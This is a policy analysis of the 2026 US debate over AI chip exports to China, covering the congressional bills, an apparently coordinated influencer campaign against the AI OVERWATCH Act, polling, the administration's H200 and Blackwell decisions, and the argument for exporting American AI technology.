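### Different reasons for the same limits

FDD Action's signatories argue that the United States should not export chips that an adversary could use to kill Americans. They cite the Chinese military's plans to use AI in drone warfare, missile defense and psychological operations.

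American Compass, Cass's group, makes an argument about trade. Nvidia hopes to win the Chinese market, but the group thinks China will not let any American company keep it. In its view, China welcomes foreign firms, takes their technology and then pushes them out, as it did in solar panels and telecommunications equipment. Selling chips there would therefore help a competitor without securing a lasting market.

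An AI safety group can also support the limits because training the most powerful systems takes enormous computing power, so limiting who has it limits who can build them. ARI rarely makes that case for these bills. When the Senate manager's amendment included all three bills in July 2026, Carson spoke of American leadership and of foreign rivals trying to outpace American innovation, as quoted by Rocco in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. The June letter, which the directors of ARI and the Alliance signed, does not mention the loss of human control over AI.

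Leaving that subject out makes it easier to work with conservatives, and the groups don't have to agree on what should happen next. If chips became plentiful, the scarcity argument of September 2025 would no longer apply, but the military one still would. Someone who fears AI itself may also want limits on American developers, and a group that wants American dominance has reason to oppose them.

### The January 2026 posts

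On January 14, 2026, Trump formally approved H200 sales to China. The next day, about a dozen conservative accounts on X, several with more than a million followers, began attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, which had drawn little public attention until then. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* covers the attacks most fully. It appeared in Model Republic, a newsletter of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that takes no position on the bill.

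The posts were very similar. Seven accounts wrote that the bill would "strip" Trump of power or control, four warned of a "veto" for Congress or the Democrats, and three named Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. Laura Loomer, an activist and Trump supporter, called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight."

Some of this was false. Several accounts blamed Democrats for a bill whose sponsors were then all Republicans. Loomer wrote that Jeffries could use it to "greenlight" sales to China, but it would only let Congress block them. The complaint about Trump's authority had more merit, because the bill would reduce the president's discretion and Democrats later won the House. But Jeffries could not block a sale alone, because a resolution against one would also have to pass the Senate, and the president could veto it.

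David Sacks, Trump's top adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave the campaign official backing that Thursday night. He reposted a claim by Wall Street Mav, an account with 1.7 million followers, that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staffers were behind the bill, and added "Correct." Model Republic acknowledged that Sacks may have been endorsing only the argument about presidential authority. Mast told Axios (2026) that his job was not to be "a yes-man to David Sacks" or to Huang.

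Nobody has shown who organized the posts or whether anyone paid for them. The best evidence of a common source is that two accounts wrote "AI" with a lowercase L in place of the capital I, which suggests that both copied the same text. Model Republic suspected a firm called Influenceable. The Texas Tribune (2023) had reported that the firm recruited young conservatives to promote political campaigns and films without disclosing the business relationship. Several of the accounts had apparently taken part in its past campaigns, and Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* later identified one of the participants, Gentry Gevers, as a recruiter for the firm.

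None of this identifies a client. Nvidia opposed the bill and stood to gain if it failed, but that motive does not show that it paid. Nvidia and Influenceable did not answer Model Republic's questions, and Loomer has denied taking money for posts. The Daily Caller News Foundation (2026), a conservative newswire, reported that no direct evidence tied the influencers to a paid campaign. But Mast wrote to Huang on X about "you and your paid minions", and in another post he told the influencers that they had copied Nvidia's talking points, including a spelling error.

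ARI replied with a fact sheet, sent to Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee before they voted on January 21. According to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, ARI pointed to China's admission that it could not beat the United States in AI without better chips. It also argued that the bill would advance Trump's AI Action Plan by speeding up exports to allies. That argument gave Republicans a way to vote for the bill without seeming to oppose Trump.

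The posts clearly did not soften the bill in committee, which approved it almost unanimously after a bipartisan deal added a two-year ban on Blackwell sales. It is harder to tell whether the posts made House leaders more cautious. Scalise, who largely controls which bills reach the floor, had taken no position.

### Who pays the supporters?

The "Never Trumper" label fits few of the people involved. It makes no sense for Mast or Heritage Action. The signatories of the June letter include Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, but also David Feith, who served in both Trump administrations. The label is more plausible for Cass. The Pinpoint Policy Institute (2026), a critic of American Compass, has collected his old remarks about Trump, including "disaster in many ways". Yet Vice President JD Vance spoke at American Compass's anniversary gala in 2025.

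The charge about donors has more support in public records. American Compass has received much of its money from the Hewlett Foundation and the Omidyar Network, according to NOTUS's *Why Foundations That Back Progressives Are Funding a Leading Conservative Think Tank*. Both also fund progressive causes. The Daily Beast found other gifts in the group's tax return, including $250,000 since 2020 from the Action Now Initiative, a center-left group run by the billionaire John Arnold, and $200,000 from the Walton Family Foundation.

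Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also lists the Omidyar Network among its donors, along with Inclusive Abundance Action and Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, recommended a $3 million grant to ARI over two years as part of its work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

Liberal foundations therefore help fund two of the six groups, but the records contain no sign that they determine what those groups say about chips. Opposition to open trade with China is central to American Compass's work. Fox News' *China's rare earth dominance a 'national security threat,' strategist warns* reported that Qualcomm, a chip company with large sales in China, helped pay for the group's 2025 gala, yet Cass has still argued against loosening chip controls. ARI's case is simpler, because a funder worried about AI risk gave money to a group that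 lobbies on AI risk.

Carson also helped found Public First Action, a political network that supports AI safety rules. It has passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

### What the public thinks

On December 5, 2026, Banks told a defense forum in California that "over 60 per cent of Americans" opposed sending China the highest-end chips. His source was the Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), conducted in the days after the midterm elections. But IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that 57 percent of respondents supported strict limits on such sales and 36 percent opposed them. The only figure on chips above 60 percent came from a question about priorities.

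The previous year's survey, the Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025), covered 2,507 adults by telephone and online and put each chip question to half of them. One asked about the government "strictly limiting American companies from selling the most advanced" AI chips to China. The other asked whether trade policy should give priority to preventing China's military from developing advanced AI or to ensuring that American companies can sell their technology abroad. The answers have since moved in opposite directions:

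| Question | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China | 65% support, 31% oppose | 57% support, 36% oppose |
| Which should come first? | 55% holding back China's military AI, 36% selling abroad | 64% holding back China's military AI, 24% selling abroad |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the eight-point fall if the 2026 sample was of similar size, since the margin of error for each half of the 2025 sample was 2.8 points. The rise in the second row may be partly due to wording. IANS described the 2026 choice as preventing China from gaining "a military advantage" in AI, which is easier to agree with than stopping its military from developing AI at all.

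The 2025 question about limits does not mention Congress. Someone who trusts Trump to set the limits and someone who wants them in law could both answer yes, so the result is weak evidence of whether the public wants a statute.

The AI Policy Institute asked about the bills in an online poll of 1,023 likely voters on June 18, 2026. Its *Export Control Toplines* (2026) shows 66 percent in favor of the AI OVERWATCH Act and 13 percent against, 63 to 14 for the MATCH Act, and 60 to 15 for the Chip Security Act. Respondents learned only that the AI OVERWATCH Act would "strengthen congressional oversight" of chip exports to countries of concern. They heard no argument against it and nothing about a ban or lost sales. Even so, 21 to 24 percent were unsure about each bill, which suggests many of the others were reacting to a description they had just read.

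YouGov polled 1,000 registered voters for American Compass (2026) in early May. After considering arguments for and against selling AI chips to China, 58 percent wanted no sales, 33 percent would sell only chips a year or two behind the best, and 9 percent would sell the most advanced chips. Half of Democrats and two-thirds of Republicans favored the full ban, but only 39 percent of Generation Z did.

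The wording leaned slightly toward a ban, because only the case for prohibition included a rebuttal of the other side. Still, 91 percent rejected selling the best chips after hearing a reason to sell them, which is better evidence of support for a Blackwell ban than the one-sided June poll.

In the same survey, 66 percent wanted Trump to seek a deal with Xi for more economic cooperation, and 12 percent preferred a hard line. Even among respondents who took the tougher position on every China question, 55 percent wanted the deal. Most voters apparently see no conflict between refusing to sell China chips and trading more with it, but they have not had to choose between the two, as they would if Beijing made chip sales a condition of the deal.

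## What do the White House and the Commerce Department want?

The Trump administration lets Nvidia and AMD sell China AI chips that are a generation behind the best, and it takes a share of the revenue. It also wants to be able to change those terms. This probably explains much of its resistance to the bills, because the version of the AI OVERWATCH Act in the December 2026 agreement would leave most of the current policy in place.

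### The H200 decision

Trump's decision on the H200 is the clearest statement of the policy. On December 8, 2025, he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the chip and that the US government would get 25 percent of the money. Huang told two House committees in an interview on December 1, 2026, that Trump had asked for 50 percent, Huang had suggested 15, and Trump had decided on 25, according to the transcript quoted by Cameron (2026) in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Huang's suggestion matched the 15 percent of revenue that Nvidia and AMD had already agreed to hand over from sales of weaker chips made for China.

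The arrangement gives the government a financial interest in the sales it licenses. Huang valued the Chinese market that Nvidia has left behind at about $100 billion a year, and a quarter of that would be $25 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists the government's authority to take a share of licensed chip sales among the issues Congress may want to examine.

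The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a rule on January 13, 2026. Exporters must screen customers, stay within the cap on volume, and show that their sales will not reduce the production capacity available to US customers. The chips must also pass independent tests of performance and security in the United States, according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, explained, "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security."

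Mast released the licensing records in November 2026. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s, according to Cameron. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

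Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than the US has approved. The records are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Kessler told a congressional hearing on July 14 that China and Hong Kong had bought only "a small quantity of chips". He added that BIS had refused some purchase orders and that buyers had to accept inspections. He did not say whether any inspection had taken place, and he did not rule out further sales.

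The Foundation for Defense of Democracies objected that even small shipments help China. In FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), Jack Burnham argued that Beijing was using the H200 to relieve a shortage while its own chipmakers caught up, and would stop buying once they had. He may be right about Beijing's plans, but so few chips have been delivered that the H200 decision has barely tested the administration's hopes for the sales or its critics' fears. The sales have probably also earned the government little money.

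### Who shapes the policy?

By Huang's account, Trump personally negotiated the terms for the H200. The people around the president have disagreed about how much to sell:

| Official | Role | Position on chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026 | Ease controls so that US companies can compete with Huawei |
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary | Opposed Blackwell sales in October 2025; his department licenses the H200 |
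| Jeffrey Kessler | Head of BIS | Supports H200 sales "under controlled conditions" |
| Marco Rubio | Secretary of state | Opposed Blackwell sales in October 2025 |
| Jamieson Greer | US trade representative | Opposed Blackwell sales in October 2025 |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Wants the chip curbs enforced |

Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, did more than anyone else in the administration to argue for wider sales and against the bills. In September 2025 he warned that China was quickly reducing its reliance on American chips. According to a summary by the law firm Akin, *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), he argued that Huawei could win the AI race unless Washington eased its export controls and let American firms sell more widely, above all in allied countries.

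Sacks held the White House post as a special government employee, a temporary status that allows 130 days of work a year. In September 2025, Warren and seven other members of Congress asked whether he had exceeded that limit. Sacks left the post in March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. The council, which includes Huang, can recommend policy but has no power over licenses.

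The other co-chair is Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser. He has promoted American AI mainly through research policy. In September 2025, he and the budget director, Russell Vought, issued a memo setting priorities for federal research, including new computing architectures. The memo belongs to the same program of deregulation and wider technology exports, but it was not about chip sales to China.

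Sriram Krishnan, another former Silicon Valley investor, helped Sacks design that program. By the summer of 2026 Krishnan was about to leave as well, and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing the work of both men, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Baasch had worked with them to influence AI policy in Congress, including their effort to override state AI laws.

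The same article describes Lutnick, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, as gaining influence. Its examples mostly concern the safety of AI models, so they are weaker evidence of who decides chip policy. Lutnick has a direct role in chip policy because BIS is part of the Commerce Department, but his position has since become less secure. By December 4, senators had voted to subpoena him if he skips a December 17 hearing about Nvidia chips in China, according to a headline on the site that published Faisal's report.

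### The argument over Blackwell

In October 2025 Trump was preparing to meet Xi Jinping in South Korea. He had called Nvidia's Blackwell chip "super-duper" and suggested that it might come up at the meeting. Huang wanted Trump to discuss chip sales with Xi.

Rubio told Trump that selling Blackwell chips would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI data centers. Greer and Lutnick also opposed the sales, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Magzter. The United States was already preparing other concessions in exchange for exports of Chinese rare-earth magnets. After the meeting with Xi, on October 30, Trump told reporters, "We're not talking about the Blackwell", as quoted in Evertiq's *Trump-Xi meeting leaves Nvidia Blackwell chips off the table* (2025).

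This episode gives the administration a reasonable answer to people who want a statute. Trump considered a risky sale, the cabinet objected, and the sale did not happen, all without an act of Congress. But the result held only as long as Trump agreed with it. Less than six weeks later he approved H200 sales, and the Commerce Department under Lutnick wrote the rule allowing them.

Lutnick's record is consistent if one accepts that a chip one generation behind poses an acceptable risk. But Blackwell will meet that standard once Nvidia has a newer generation on sale. *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on December 1, 2026, Trump suggested some openness to selling Blackwell at that point. A numerical limit set in law would not change with each new generation of chips.

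### Selling chips and keeping a free hand

The administration and its allies object to the bills for two reasons, which are easy to confuse but don't depend on each other. The first is that some sales to China serve American interests. The second is that Congress should not bind the president in trade talks, whatever the right limit may be.

The administration argues for sales because it wants to export the American AI stack, a package of US-made chips, cloud services, models and software. Kessler said that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions*, by the law firm Mintz, reports that the administration also argued that the GAIN AI Act would burden foreign buyers and push them toward other suppliers, particularly Chinese ones. This reasoning supports a limit high enough for companies like Nvidia to compete,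 but it doesn't support leaving the limit out of the law, since Congress could write a statute that allows the H200.

The argument for flexibility is that China controls goods the United States needs, such as rare-earth magnets, and a president can bargain for those goods by offering to loosen chip controls or threatening to tighten them. An offer to loosen them works only if Beijing believes the president can deliver it, and a statutory ban would take that power away. Someone who thinks China should get no advanced chips could still want the president to keep the option as a threat or a last resort.

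Sacks endorsed this argument in January 2026, when he marked as "Correct" a post saying that the AI OVERWATCH Act "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", as quoted in Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. The same post claimed that the bill would limit the president's ability to "restrict" exports, which is wrong. The bill's limits on sales to China would restrict only his ability to loosen the rules, and he could still refuse any license for China or tighten the rules further.

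Some officials had been open about treating chips as something to trade. In July 2025, two senior House Democrats, Gregory Meeks of New York and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, complained to Lutnick that senior officials had publicly called AI chips a "negotiating chip". They objected that this undermined the national security purpose of export controls (Representative Gregory Meeks's office, 2025). After Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent, Krishnamoorthi said, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either."

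Some former officials have pointed out that the United States used to reject Chinese attempts to negotiate over export controls, the Congressional Research Service reports. If Beijing learns that the controls are negotiable, it has a reason to withhold magnets or other goods until Washington loosens the controls. A statute could strengthen the president's position here, because a president with no legal power to approve sales of Blackwell chips can refuse the demand without appearing stubborn.

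It is unclear how often the administration has used chips in talks with China. Trump said in October 2025 that Blackwell was not under discussion, although other semiconductors were. After a 2026 summit in Beijing, Greer said, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting", according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*. The best-documented concession in the H200 decision came from Nvidia, which agreed to pay 25 percent.

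The controls may still give Trump leverage. Negotiators can take a subject into account without discussing it at the main meeting, and Beijing plainly cares about the bills, since China's commerce ministry publicly attacked the MATCH Act in the days before the Beijing summit. While the bills are pending, the White House could use that interest by offering to resist them or warning that it cannot stop them.

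How much flexibility the president would lose also depends on the bill. The SAFE Chips Act would block licenses even for the H200 for at least 30 months, while the AI OVERWATCH Act would still allow them, subject to review. A president who plans to keep Blackwell out of China for the 18 months of the ban would lose only the ability to change that plan.

Darrell Issa, a California Republican, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 that "Congress is not a good regulator," then voted "present" on the AI OVERWATCH Act. He argued that chips change faster than laws do and that a review at the end of a license application could delay production. He suggested moving the review to the beginning and asked the sponsors to revise the bill with the administration. An earlier review would address the delay, but the bill's thresholds could still go out of date.

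### From open opposition to help with the text

In 2025 the White House openly opposed the GAIN AI Act. In September, Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop it, and by November the White House Office of Legislative Affairs, which handles relations with Congress, had joined the effort, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House moves to block bill restricting AI chip exports* (2025).

The H200 rule then did part of what that bill was meant to do. Senator Jim Banks's office has written that the rule incorporated the "core principles" of the GAIN AI Act. This is partly right, since exporters must now show that their sales do not come at the expense of American buyers. But the administration gave up no control, because Commerce decides whether exporters have met this condition and can drop it by writing another rule.

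Banks similarly says the AI OVERWATCH Act "codifies" the controls in the H200 rule. If so, an official who worries only about losing sales should object to little of the bill. Someone who wants to preserve the president's discretion would still object, because even a president's own policy is harder to change once it is law.

In January 2026 the administration appeared to be on both sides of that bill. Within days of Sacks's post, Mast told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the revised text was based partly on "technical assistance" from the administration. On X, Mast replied that Sacks was free to advise the president in favor of H200 sales, but added, "I advise the opposite."

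Before a committee votes on a bill, its staff often ask the agency that would carry it out to check the draft, a routine step called technical assistance. The agency's lawyers and engineers point out definitions that conflict with existing rules, unworkable deadlines, or thresholds that would cover the wrong products. They commonly add that their comments do not represent the administration's position.

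An administration formally takes a position on a bill through a Statement of Administration Policy, which the White House budget office issues as the bill approaches a vote. The statement can support the bill, oppose it, or warn of a veto. Technical comments do none of these things. An administration may give them because it likes a bill, or because it dislikes a bill that looks likely to pass and wants to make it less objectionable.

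By the summer of 2026, the White House's public position had become less clear. The three bills went into the Senate's manager's amendment "following White House technical assistance", according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*. In mid-July, the administration had still not publicly stated its views on the bills, according to the news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. On August 27, Chalfant reported that all three faced White House opposition, but did not name an official or say what form the opposition took.

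These reports can all be true. Staff at BIS may have corrected the drafts while political advisers tried to keep them out of the defense bill, or the same people may have done both. The events of January show that this had happened before, so it would be a mistake to read the technical assistance as a change in position.

The White House did change how it pursued its aims. In 2025 Sacks argued against the bill in public, and officials called House leaders to stop it. In 2026, after Sacks had left the White House, the administration helped with the text and kept its public position vague. The AI OVERWATCH Act also became easier for the administration to accept, because its ban on Blackwell sales was shortened and, judging by the July summary, it no longer cancels existing licenses. The White House may have asked for those changes, but neither Axios nor Banks has attributed them to it.

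By early December, Trump's remarks still left room for doubt. Two days after he talked about selling Blackwell once it was older, EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026) reported that he had said China should not get access to the technology.

### The administration's defense of its record

The White House tells its critics that it already has strict controls, which its spokesman, Kush Desai, called the "most rigorous" in modern history. Treasury Secretary Bessent was more modest in November 2026, saying of the chip curbs, "We just need them enforced" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*). That could be an argument against new legislation, though it would also fit the Chip Security Act, which is mainly about enforcement.

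The administration has tried to stop Nvidia's B200 chips from reaching China through third countries, as Roll Call noted. In December 2025, the Justice Department arrested two men in an investigation of a Houston-based smuggling ring that allegedly sent H200s and other chips to Chinese firms.

On November 16, 2026, BIS issued new controls on advanced chips and on some remote uses of foreign data centers. A law firm's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, called the rule "long-awaited". It addresses by regulation part of the problem that the Remote Access Security Act was meant to solve. But the timing helps supporters of a statute. Dille described the rule as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, and a statute might have required action before the scandal.

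On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that companies need a license to sell advanced chips such as Blackwell to any business whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the subsidiary is elsewhere. Burnham says Commerce had opened a gap by suspending the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for controlling chip exports worldwide, and that Chinese firms could then buy advanced chips without a license for more than a year. Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). If the officials are right, the license requirement was in force all along, but BIS had left it so unclear that it needed to remind companies publicly.

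Desai's charge against the Biden administration is partly fair, since Biden's officials let Nvidia sell some chips to China, including the H20. But Trump's administration opened the way for China to buy the H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20.

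## What is the case for exporting the American AI stack, and does it hold?

People who want to keep selling AI chips to China usually start from a broader argument about exports. It runs in five steps:

1. Foreign buyers will get AI chips from someone. If American companies don't supply them, Chinese companies eventually will.
2. Developers who build on Nvidia's software tend to stay with Nvidia, because switching to another company's chips takes a lot of work.
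3. Foreign sales help pay for the research behind the next American chips.
4. When Washington blocks a sale to China, the money goes to Chinese chipmakers, above all Huawei.
5. Exporting widely therefore keeps other countries dependent on American technology, perhaps including China, and gives Washington leverage over them.

Sacks applied this argument to China. As Khawam summarizes it, Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a stronger reason to develop its own. Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, while holding back the best chips. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*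 (2026).

The argument is much stronger for allies than for China, and the government's own export program is about allies.

### Selling to allies

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the Commerce and State departments to work with industry on "full-stack AI export packages" for American allies, MeriTalk reported. Trump signed an executive order the same month to set up a program for these packages. A full-stack package includes chips, cloud services, models, security software and the systems that prepare data, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. One stated goal of the program is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.

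The program took more than a year to choose any packages. Commerce launched it in October 2025 and accepted applications from April to June 2026. It received 78, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On November 16 it named the first 33 groups of companies. American commercial diplomats will offer their packages to foreign governments from a "menu", and the companies will get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new official term for AI.) The original offer sounded more generous. *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (Axios, 2025) listed federal loans and government investment among the benefits.

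It is too early to tell whether the program will win customers that American companies would otherwise have lost. In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June that the program could become a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The risk is greatest for chips, because Nvidia already has more orders than it can fill. Diplomatic help and cheap financing could matter more for cloud services and software, or in poorer countries where a Chinese company offers a lower price.

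Governments have also agreed directly on large chip sales. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department (2026) announced that it would authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centers in Qatar. The deal includes rules on physical security, remote access and customer screening, and BIS will monitor compliance.

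Someone can accept the whole case for the export program and still want to ban chip sales to China. Most supporters of the chip bills want the kind of exports it promotes. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make it easier for American companies to move chips to their own data centers in friendly countries. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), William Kimmitt, who runs the program, described its purpose as exporting AI "to allies around the world".

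Even among allies, a Huawei takeover of the market is mostly a future threat. In June 2025 Kessler told a congressional hearing that Huawei would make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, and most or all of them would go to buyers in China. In March 2026 Khawam still described the Ascend chips as significantly behind Nvidia's in performance and manufacturing scale. Because Huawei can't meet demand in China, it can't supply many other countries, and a foreign government that Washington turned down this year would probably have to wait for chips.

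The European Commission has opened bidding for up to seven AI "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) predicts that Nvidia will supply all of those chips. Still, an early choice of supplier can last for years, because a country's engineers learn to use the first chips it buys and write software for them. It is therefore reasonable to sell to allies now, before Huawei has much to offer them.

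### How firmly does Nvidia's software hold its users?

Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, a software platform for running calculations on them. Most AI developers rarely write CUDA code themselves, but their tools depend on it. To move a model to Huawei's chips, engineers have to replace the code that relies on CUDA, fix whatever runs slowly on the new chips, and check that the results still match. Few developers would do this by choice while they can still get Nvidia chips.

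Chinese developers clearly do use Nvidia's chips. When Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that its chips ran every leading AI model, it named DeepSeek, Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, according to the transcript of its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). But it also named Gemini, which Google trains on chips of its own design. The largest developers can afford to support more than one kind of chip. Nvidia suggested that its software gives it the greatest advantage with customers who have "no interest in designing their own custom silicon."

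Some of the most important buyers in China don't fit that description. Alibaba and Baidu both had US approval to buy American chips, but they also design their own AI chips. They would probably prefer Nvidia's for now, but they have the engineers to switch away from them.

A government can also turn companies away from Nvidia's chips, even if their engineers are attached to its CUDA software. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. He blamed US policy, and US controls did keep Nvidia's best chips out. But Washington had allowed sales of the H20 again that summer, and Beijing responded by telling Chinese companies not to buy it, despite their years of near-total dependence on Nvidia.

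The argument also assumes that dependence would give Washington leverage over China. Washington can stop future deliveries, but a chip that a Chinese company already owns will keep working for years. If the company rents computing power instead, the owner of the data center can cut it off immediately. So if dependence is the goal, renting chips to Chinese companies from data centers abroad would serve it better than selling them.

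Yet in November 2026 the administration restricted those rentals. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), companies need a license to export advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The bureau wants to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced AI models on American chips. It exempted systems that recommend products in online stores and posts on social media, which it considers less dangerous.

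The rule does not ban rentals, since BIS will consider applications case by case, as it does for the H200. An official could defend both policies by saying that Chinese companies may use American chips under supervision. That sensible defense treats Chinese access to the chips as a risk to manage, whereas Lutnick, in his remark about addiction, described it as something to encourage.

### Do sales to China pay for American research?

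The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade group with 80 members, including Nvidia and AMD. Its senior vice president, Mike Flynn, told the Senate Banking Committee that foreign customers accounted for about three-quarters of the American semiconductor industry's sales in 2023, and that companies invested much of the revenue at home (Flynn, 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). The figure shows that the industry needs foreign markets, but it covers every kind of chip and every foreign country, so it is weak evidence about AI chip sales to China.

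In the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026, Nvidia made less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue from H200 sales to China. Yet it spent $7.05 billion on research and development, 64 percent more than a year earlier, according to the results that Nvidia (2026) published in August. It also returned $26 billion to shareholders, almost four times what it spent on research, so it clearly had money for more research.

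A sale to China may not have added much revenue. Nvidia told investors it expected supply to limit its growth at least through the end of its 2028 fiscal year. While supply is short, a chip sold to China may use parts and factory time that could have gone into a chip for another customer, though how much the two compete for these resources is disputed. Nvidia also said its H200 shipments earned less than its average margin.

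The argument about research would become stronger if supply caught up with demand. Huang's estimate of $100 billion a year for the Chinese market is nearly a quarter of Nvidia's current annualized data-center revenue. Losing that much potential revenue would have some effect on any company's plans. But this argument applies to the later 2020s, and it assumes that Beijing would let Nvidia have the market.

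### Why China bought so few H200s

When Washington approved H200 exports to China in December 2025, Chinese officials held emergency meetings and told technology companies to pause their orders, as Khawam recounts. They later gave some large companies conditional approval, reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well. Strict American licensing terms also delayed shipments.

The first H200s under the new licenses arrived in the quarter that ended in July, so the much-quoted figure of less than 1 percent describes the beginning of deliveries. Sales in the next quarter, which ended on October 25, were more than two and a half times as large. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, puts them at $2.4 billion. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data-center revenue for the same period, so China's share was about 2.2 percent.

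Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive when Huang resigned in November 2026, told investors on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that this raised doubts about the future of the licensing arrangement. Nvidia's decision came a week after Huang's resignation and a day after the new rule on remote access, and it is not evidence that Chinese companies had lost interest.

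Until then, weak sales had helped both sides of the argument in Congress. Nvidia said its licenses had attracted little interest, Roll Call reported in September. Supporters of sales could argue that China was already managing without American chips, so stricter limits would achieve little, and that such a small trade posed little danger. Supporters of the bills could reply that a trade this small did not make China dependent on American chips and paid for almost no research, so the United States would lose very little by banning it.

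Both sides were too quick to treat small sales as evidence of weak demand, because sales also depended on Washington licensing the chips and Beijing letting them in. The licensing records that Mast released show that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips. Some of those requests may have been speculative, but they suggest that Chinese companies wanted far more chips than they received.

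Beijing may have refused to allow imports because it was holding out for something better. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". AJ Kourabi of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thinks China wants to become self-sufficient while getting the best chips it can in the meantime.

If they are right, the AI OVERWATCH Act could make Beijing more willing to accept H200s, because a ban on Blackwell sales would give it less reason to wait for Blackwell chips. Someone who wants no American chips to reach China therefore has reason to worry about how Commerce would use its remaining power to license the H200.

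### Extra chips or replacements?

Whether a blocked sale helps Huawei depends on whether Huawei has more chips to sell. Suppose it can make 100 chips and Chinese companies want 300. If Washington blocks a sale of 50 Nvidia chips, Huawei still sells 100, and China ends up with 50 fewer. Huawei might raise its prices, and it could show investors a larger future market, but it couldn't immediately replace the lost sales. If Huawei could make 300 chips, the same decision would let it sell 50 more, and China would have just as many chips, though some would be of lower quality.

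China looks much more like the first case. Khawam's figures imply that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of about 450,000 H200s in 2026. On that basis, American chips could have increased China's new supply by these amounts:

| American chips added | Number of H200s | China's new supply, compared with Chinese chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October 25, 2026 | About 96,000 | 1.2 times |
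| All the H200s that BIS had approved by May 2026 | Nearly 580,000 | 2.3 times |
| The most that the January 2026 rule allows | Nearly 900,000 | 3 times |

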